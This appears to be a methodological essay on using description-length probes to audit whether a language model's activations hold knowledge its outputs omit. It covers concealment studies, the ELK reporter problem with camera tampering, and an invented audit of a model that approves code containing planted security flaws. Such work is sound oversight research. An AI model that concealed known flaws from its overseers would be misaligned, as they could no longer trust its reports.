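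Some empirical evidence also links how extractable a feature is to whether a model uses it. *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of document-retrieval models, measures extractability by dividing the codelength for guessing by the online codelength. It describes extractability as a predictor of shortcut learning, where a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. It also cites a 2022 finding that the extractability of gender in language models predicts gender bias in classifying biographies and in working out whom a pronoun refers to.

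The layer where a concept is easiest to decode is often not the layer where the network uses it most. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, the effect was mild until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, although linear probes for parts of speech work best on earlier layers. In Chronos-Bolt, the labels were almost equally compressible after the first and last decoder blocks, but erasing the frequency distinction slightly reduced the error at the first and increased it at the last. A layer may also just pass on a concept that was already easy to decode from the input. A long code does not show that a concept is unused, because the later layers may contain information that makes the concept easier to decode and that the researcher lacks.

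The most direct counterexample is *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), which examined training methods meant to stop language models from relying on shortcuts, such as assuming that two sentences agree because they share many words. Measured with MDL probes, the shortcut features became easier to extract after this training. Someone who judged the methods by codelength alone would have concluded that the models now relied more on the shortcuts.

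## Checking claims that a model has hidden knowledge

Codelengths support three claims an auditor might make about a model's hidden knowledge to very different degrees. Suppose a language model reviews a change to a program and approves it, but a probe on its activations predicts that the change contains a security flaw. The auditor might claim that the activations reveal a fact the output omits. If the probe had not detected the flaw, the auditor might have claimed that the model lacks the knowledge needed to spot it. If probes did better on this model than on another, the auditor might claim that this model has more of that knowledge.

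### What a codelength can support

A measured codelength is only an upper bound, since a better decoder might give a shorter code. It is therefore much easier to show that activations contain information about the labels than to show that they don't. If a code fixed in advance saves far more bits than chance allows, the activations contain such information, and finding a better decoder can't overturn that result. If none of the decoders tried saves any bits, the activations may still determine every label, as in the enciphered case.

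Logistic regression can support a limited claim that information is absent. Training reliably finds the best linear decoder, so a V-information close to zero on a large sample shows that linear decoders of these activations can't predict the label. A larger family of decoders may still predict it, as the parity case shows. The model's behaviour doesn't establish whether it has the knowledge either, which is why Donoway and colleagues turned to excess description length.

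Ranking two models by their best known decoders can give the wrong order, because each decoder gives only an upper bound on description length. If the best known decoders need 1,000 bits for one model and 1,500 for a second, the shortest possible codes might take 900 bits for the first and 200 for the second.

| Claim | V-information | MDL probing | Structure-function curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations reveal a fact | Yes, to decoders in V | Yes, if a code fixed in advance saves many bits | Yes, and the curve gives the length of a decoder that is enough |
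| The model lacks the fact | Only that no decoder in V can read it, and only if training finds the best one | No | No, because the true curve may be lower |
| One model has more of the knowledge | Only for decoders in V | Only for the chosen code and training procedure | Only for the chosen code and the decoders found, though possibly at every length |

The claim that the output omits a fact is also a claim of absence. The auditor has to show that a decoder can't recover the fact from the output, but a better decoder might succeed. The same problem arises when an auditor claims that the activations reveal more than the input does. Most of the disputes below concern how hard researchers tried to recover the fact from the output or the input.

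### Hidden from which output?

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, could tell if a conclusion followed from a set of logical premises. Of 1,200 conclusions, half were valid and half were wrong because of a single edit, such as an added "not". The model answered "YES" every time, so its answers carried no information about which conclusions were valid. But a linear probe on layer 18 had a 0.964 chance of ranking a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one, even for argument structures missing from the probe's training data.

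Villuri and colleagues then looked at the model's logits, the scores it gives every possible next token before choosing one. They call the logit for "YES" minus the logit for "NO" the margin. Without any probe, the margin was higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones 88.7 percent of the time. The model always answered "YES" because the margin was positive on every trial, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold of zero. Moving the threshold, a single number they fitted on other argument structures, raised accuracy from 50 to 81.0 percent.

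We can express these results as codelengths by treating each verdict as a prediction whose confidence equals its accuracy, which was 89.8 percent for the probe. Each label takes 1 bit given the written answer, 0.70 bits given the margin with the new threshold, and 0.48 bits given the probe's verdict. The margin, which uses only two output scores, therefore provides more than half of the probe's saving. The probe's advantage over the margin in ranking was smaller in larger models, falling from 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 at 8 billion, although the smaller figure was still just above zero at 95 percent confidence.

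Comparing the probe with the margin can show why a model's answers are uninformative. If the margin ranks the cases well, the threshold is wrong. If only the probe ranks them well, the activations contain information that is missing from the output scores, which Villuri and colleagues call concealment. They classify cases where both fail as absence, but their abstract uses "undetected", which is the better word because a linear probe would also fail in the parity case. Their example is a maze task in which the model judges whether an ant ends up at a given position after four to six moves. The margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, where 0.5 is chance. With two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

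The fault can also lie in the matrix that turns a model's final activations into logits. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-1B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. At an early checkpoint, the model preferred "is" to "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When they applied the matrix from the end of training to the same activations, "are" scored higher. To check that probes were not finding something trivial, they also probed the untrained network, the prompt's tokens alone, and random numbers. They then trained small models that differed only in how fast this matrix learned. When it learned faster, the gap between what a probe could read and what the model expressed closed sooner.

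An auditor also has to say how much of the output they examined. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models questions with one-word answers about images, such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes on the activations could recover almost every attribute of the scene. The logits for "yes" and "no" mainly revealed things that affected the answer, such as how much noise the image contained. With more of the top logits, probes could also recover the sphere's size and material, which weren't mentioned in the question, and to some degree the other objects. Many companies' interfaces show users the top 20 logits, so a fact missing from a one-word answer may not be hidden from those users.

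In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported that a model's activations contain more information about which answers are correct than its output uses. They used 50 labelled questions to compute the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers, then scored new answers by how far their activations lay in that direction. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this method chose the right answer 61.1 percent of the time for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, compared with 41.0 percent for choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the method did better by 38.1 to 51.8 percentage points across five models.

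But this output baseline scored each answer separately, without giving the model the other options. A stronger test of the output would put all the options in one prompt, labelled with letters, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters. Beating the weaker baseline shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but it doesn't show that this information is missing from the output.

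### Whether the input already gives the answer away

A probe that predicts whether a model's answer is right may only be detecting that the question is hard, which is often clear from its text. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on the activations predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the strongest baseline that used only the prompt. On obscure questions, it did 2.5 points worse than the baseline. Results varied by 3.1 to 6.3 points between subsets of the data, so neither difference is strong evidence. The paper argues that activations must contain information about whether the model will refuse to answer, because the model itself determines that. But the model need not represent whether its answer is correct, since that depends on facts about the world.

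Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, that when a model produced a falsehood by recalling things it associates with the subject, its activations largely overlapped with those for true answers. Only false answers produced without such associations formed clusters that a detector could separate. A probe trained on both kinds of false answer could therefore appear to detect falsehood when it was detecting whether the model had recalled such associations.

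Other simple baselines have been just as hard to beat:

- *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicted which physics problems would expose a language model's reliance on shortcuts. Adding activations to a model that combined other predictors raised its ranking score from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95 percent interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137. The combined model was also a poor baseline, since the uncertainty of the output scored 0.727 by itself.
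- *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compared two probes with a rule based only on the length of the model's written reasoning. The rule won in all 20 runs, although some of the labels wrongly marked correct answers as incorrect.
- Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, scored 0.947, and a probe scored 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so anyone could see the errors in the text.

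Probes sometimes outperform baselines that use only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict what kind of capability a request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right about the misleading aspect 79 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for text-only baselines. This is better evidence that the network has processed the request, because the wording that usually helps the baselines worked against them. But those baselines were much simpler than the network, so a stronger decoder of the text might close the gap.

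A second model is a good baseline for testing a claim that a model has special knowledge of itself. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, probes on the model's own activations did no better than probes on other models' activations. Ashuach and colleagues suggest this is because models largely answer the same questions correctly. If so, the probes may be detecting how difficult the question is, which any capable model can represent.

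### Floors and ceilings

Garg proposes reporting every probe score alongside two reference points. The floor is the best score that a restricted set of inputs allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. For a numerical target *T*, restricted inputs *O* and full input *I*, they are

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

The difference between them is the headroom, and a probe with a score of R² recovers this share of it:

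U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For example, Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on data about gene activity in single cells, for how precisely each gene's activity could be measured. The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, but sequencing depth alone gave a floor of 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second. The probe recovered 57 percent of the headroom above the floor on one dataset and 52 percent on the other, a much smaller difference than the one between the raw scores.

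A probe score can't show that a model has inferred a hidden variable if there is no headroom between the floor and the ceiling. Headroom can be missing because the target barely depends on the variable, which raises the floor, or because the full input contains little information about the variable, which lowers the ceiling. In Garg's simulated scientific studies, noisier data lowered the probe's score, mostly because the input contained less information about the variable.

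Garg also computed floors for well-known probing studies of language models, using simple features of the text such as counts of short strings of letters.

| What the probes read | Floor | Published probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 |
| Truth of statements comparing numbers | 0.97–0.99 | Little room above the floor |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
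| A user's age, gender, education or economic status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

The third row is the most convincing, because the wording of number comparisons doesn't help with translations between Spanish and English. For places across the whole world, the floor was 0.61, but the probes recovered 63 to 77 percent of the headroom. The conversations in the last row came from role-play written to reveal the user's attributes. Because the floor there is high, these probes can't show whether the model represents those attributes.

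The share depends on which inputs the researcher includes in the floor, so Garg recommends choosing them before looking at the probe scores, or reporting the share for several nested sets of inputs. Underestimating the floor or the ceiling makes the share too high. For most of the language-model studies, the true ceiling was unknown, so Garg set it to 1, which can only lower the share.

We can define a floor and a ceiling for codelengths in the same way, but limited decoders complicate the ceiling. In the enciphered case, suppose a layer decrypts the input and stores the label in one coordinate. Logistic regression gets 0 bits from the input and 1 bit from the layer, so a ceiling estimated from the input with the same decoders would be below the probe's score. Garg's definition avoids this by basing the ceiling on the best possible prediction from the full input, however hard that prediction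 is to compute. The auditor then needs to work out the ceiling from how the labels were produced, or set it to the maximum.

### Decoders that answer in words

Some decoders are language models. A researcher copies activations from the model under study, called the target, into a second model and asks it about them. The answers are easy to understand, but the second model has billions of parameters and has learned many facts of its own, so its answers may come from those facts instead of the activations.

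In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two methods of this kind. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the second model to answer questions about activations. Patchscopes needs no training when the second model is a copy of the target. The questions covered six kinds of facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the original text and the question, but no activations, to a copy of the target.

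On the whole, a researcher could do as well on these tests without looking inside the target model. For Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the text baseline both averaged 64 percent accuracy, and Patchscopes averaged 38 percent. For Ministral 8B, LIT averaged 61 percent, the text baseline 68 percent and Patchscopes 27 percent. LIT beat the baseline on some kinds of facts. For example, with Llama it identified athletes' sports 84 percent of the time, against 76 percent for the baseline.

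Li and colleagues then checked whether the second model could be recovering the text from the activations. They trained a model to rebuild the text and gave only the rebuilt version to an ordinary copy of Llama. It named the right currency 82 percent of the time and the right sport 76 percent of the time, compared with 79 and 84 percent for LIT. High scores therefore only require the activations to contain the name of the country or athlete, not the fact in question.

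In another test, the second model had knowledge of facts that the target lacked. It often answered from its own knowledge, so a correct description was not evidence that the target had that knowledge. In MDL terms, the sender and receiver both have the second model, so its knowledge adds nothing to the description length, like the key in a decryptor that both already have. The text baseline corrects for this because the decoder has the same knowledge on both sides of the comparison.

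In the same study, LIT's accuracy was between 0 and 20 percent on every kind of fact when Ministral was the second model for Llama's activations. With a copy of Llama as the second model, it was between 41 and 84 percent. An auditor who had tried only Ministral might have wrongly concluded that Llama's activations contained almost no information about these subjects.

### The reporter problem

The studies so far had labels that people could check, at least in principle, but an auditor may care most about facts that people can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Under some plans, someone would steal the diamond and tamper with the camera, so the predicted video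 would look fine. But the predictor has to take the tampering into account to predict that video correctly, so its activations should reflect the tampering.

A reporter is a decoder that uses those activations to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would get all of these cases right. The direct translator converts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. They give different answers only when the tampering would fool people. The training data contain no such cases, so both reporters have the same training loss.

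This resembles the reviews in which praise for the food and praise for the service always went together. The researcher could add reviews that praised only one, but in this case nobody can label the examples that would tell the reporters apart.

Because both reporters fit the labels equally well, a two-part code selects the one with the shorter description. For example, suppose that there are 64 activation bits, that we use the templates from the four test cases, and that people believe whatever the camera shows. If coordinate 9 records whether the video will show a diamond, the human simulator reads that coordinate and takes 8 bits. If coordinate 5 records whether the diamond is really there, the direct translator also takes 8 bits, so the two are tied. If the predictor instead stores the diamond's presence as the exclusive-or of three coordinates, the translator takes about 17 bits and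 the code selects the simulator. The translator is shorter only if the predictor stores the truth in a simple form and people's beliefs are harder to compute.

Preferring the shorter reporter therefore doesn't reliably select the translator, because which reporter is shorter depends on how the predictor stores its information, and the auditor doesn't know that. The problem could get worse with more capable predictors, since the translation may get longer as the predictor's model of the world becomes more complicated, while a description of how people reason about videos stays the same length.

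One correct label for a case of undetectable tampering would change the result in this example. Among 4,096 ordinary cases, it would add about 13 bits to the simulator's code, while the translator is only 9 bits longer. But people would watch the video and label the diamond as safe, so the 13 bits would be added to the translator's code instead. Christiano and colleagues point out that, in general, any mistake in the human labels favours the human simulator.

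The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later ran a contest for solutions and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes counterexamples to each main type of proposal. Several of these counterexamples apply when simulating a person is both simpler and faster than translating, so limiting the reporter's running time doesn't help in those cases either.

One group of proposals used description length more directly, by compressing the predictor's activations into the shortest form that could still be used to answer a set of questions. The counterexample is a compressor that first works out what a person would believe about the answers, then uses the best code for that distribution of beliefs. The compressed form is extremely short, but the answers it gives repeat all the person's mistakes. ARC was unsure whether anyone could compute such a code, and expected that in practice the best compressor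 would translate the predictor's knowledge in some places and imitate people in others.

Another idea was to look at the reporter's answers instead of its length. If two cases look identical to people but the diamond is missing in only one, the human simulator must give the same answer to both, so a reporter that gives different answers is not simply simulating a person. But ARC points out that a reporter could use the activations as a source of random numbers to choose between stories that fit the video. Its answers would then vary between cases that look the same without being any more accurate.

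In an audit, a short decoder trained on human judgements may therefore be reading the model's representation of what people would think. The next example avoids this problem because the auditor inserts the security flaws and so knows the true labels.

### A worked audit report

The audit below and its numbers are invented. It tests whether a model's activations reveal security flaws that the model doesn't mention in its reviews. The auditor takes 4,096 harmless changes to programs, tosses a coin for each, and uses a software tool to plant a flaw if it lands heads. The model approves every change. Sending the labels without a decoder takes 4,096 bits.

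The decoders are linear probes that read up to 64 of the 1,024 activations in layer 20. Describing a probe takes 10 bits to name each activation, 8 bits to give its weight, and another 18 bits for the number of activations and a constant term. The auditor fixed the layer, the code and the four probe sizes before seeing any labels. Choosing the best of 32 layers afterwards would have added 5 bits.

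As baselines, the auditor applies the same code to 1,024 counts of short strings in the text of each change, and to layer 20 of an untrained copy of the network. A final baseline uses only the logit for "approve" minus the logit for "reject". The columns for each probe size give the number of bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has the probe.

| What the probe reads | 1 number (36-bit probe) | 4 numbers (90-bit probe) | 16 numbers (306-bit probe) | 64 numbers (1,170-bit probe) | Shortest total, with the probe |
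|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 3,300 | 2,300 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,806 |
| Text of the change | 3,950 | 3,700 | 3,300 | 2,900 | 3,606 |
| Untrained network | 4,060 | 3,990 | 3,700 | 3,200 | 4,006 |
| Output score | 2,700 | n/a | n/a | n/a | 2,736 |

The shortest code from the activations saves 2,290 bits. If the activations were unrelated to the labels, the chance of saving that much with a code fixed in advance would be at most 2^−2,290. The untrained network saves only 90 bits, so random processing of the text doesn't explain the result.

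The first row is an estimate of the structure function. A probe that reads four activations removes 1,796 of the 2,596 bits that the probe with 16 removes, so much of the information is very easy to read. Going from 16 activations to 64 makes the probe 864 bits longer and removes only 300 more bits from the description of the labels. Using those 864 bits to memorise labels would remove 864, so the longer probe is not worth using.

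With 16 numbers, the probe saves 0.63 bits per label on the activations, 0.19 on the text and 0.10 on the untrained network. Up to about 0.07 bits of each figure could come from fitting noise, because a 306-bit probe can save roughly 306 bits on random labels. If we take 1 bit per label as the maximum saving, the activation figure is 55 percent of the way from the text figure to that maximum.

The written reviews carry no information about the flaws, because they are all approvals. But the output score saves 0.34 bits per label, more than half of what the activations save. The auditor could detect many of the flaws by changing the approval threshold, without looking inside the model. The activations still give a code 930 bits shorter than the score does, though a decoder that used more of the logits might reduce that gap.

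The auditor can use these figures to write: "For changes in which our tool planted flaws, a linear probe with a 306-bit description can read information about the flaws from layer 20. The same kind of probe gets much less from counts of strings in the text or from an untrained network. The model's written reviews omit this information, but its output scores contain part of it."

Finding flaws in code changes by probing a model's activations doesn't show that the model noticed the flaws and kept quiet. If a tool inserted the flaws into half of the changes, the probe may be detecting traces of the tool, such as unusual variable names. The auditor could use the tool to make harmless edits to the other half, then test the same probe on flaws that programmers introduced by accident. To show that the model uses the information, the auditor would need to change the activations and observe the model's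 reviews.

If the shortest code from the activations had instead taken 4,100 bits, the auditor could have reported that they found no useful linear probe of up to 64 activations at layer 20. They couldn't have certified that the model can't recognise the flaws, because it might still represent them in another layer or in a form that these probes can't read.

Finally, suppose a second model has 4,096 activations per layer, and its shortest total is 1,950 bits, also with 16 activations. The first model's code is 144 bits shorter, but 34 of those bits arise only because the second model has more activations to count and name. A different way of encoding the weights, or a longer search for good probes, could easily reverse the remaining 110-bit difference. The auditor can report that flaws were slightly easier to read from the first model with this code, but not that the first model has more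 knowledge of them.
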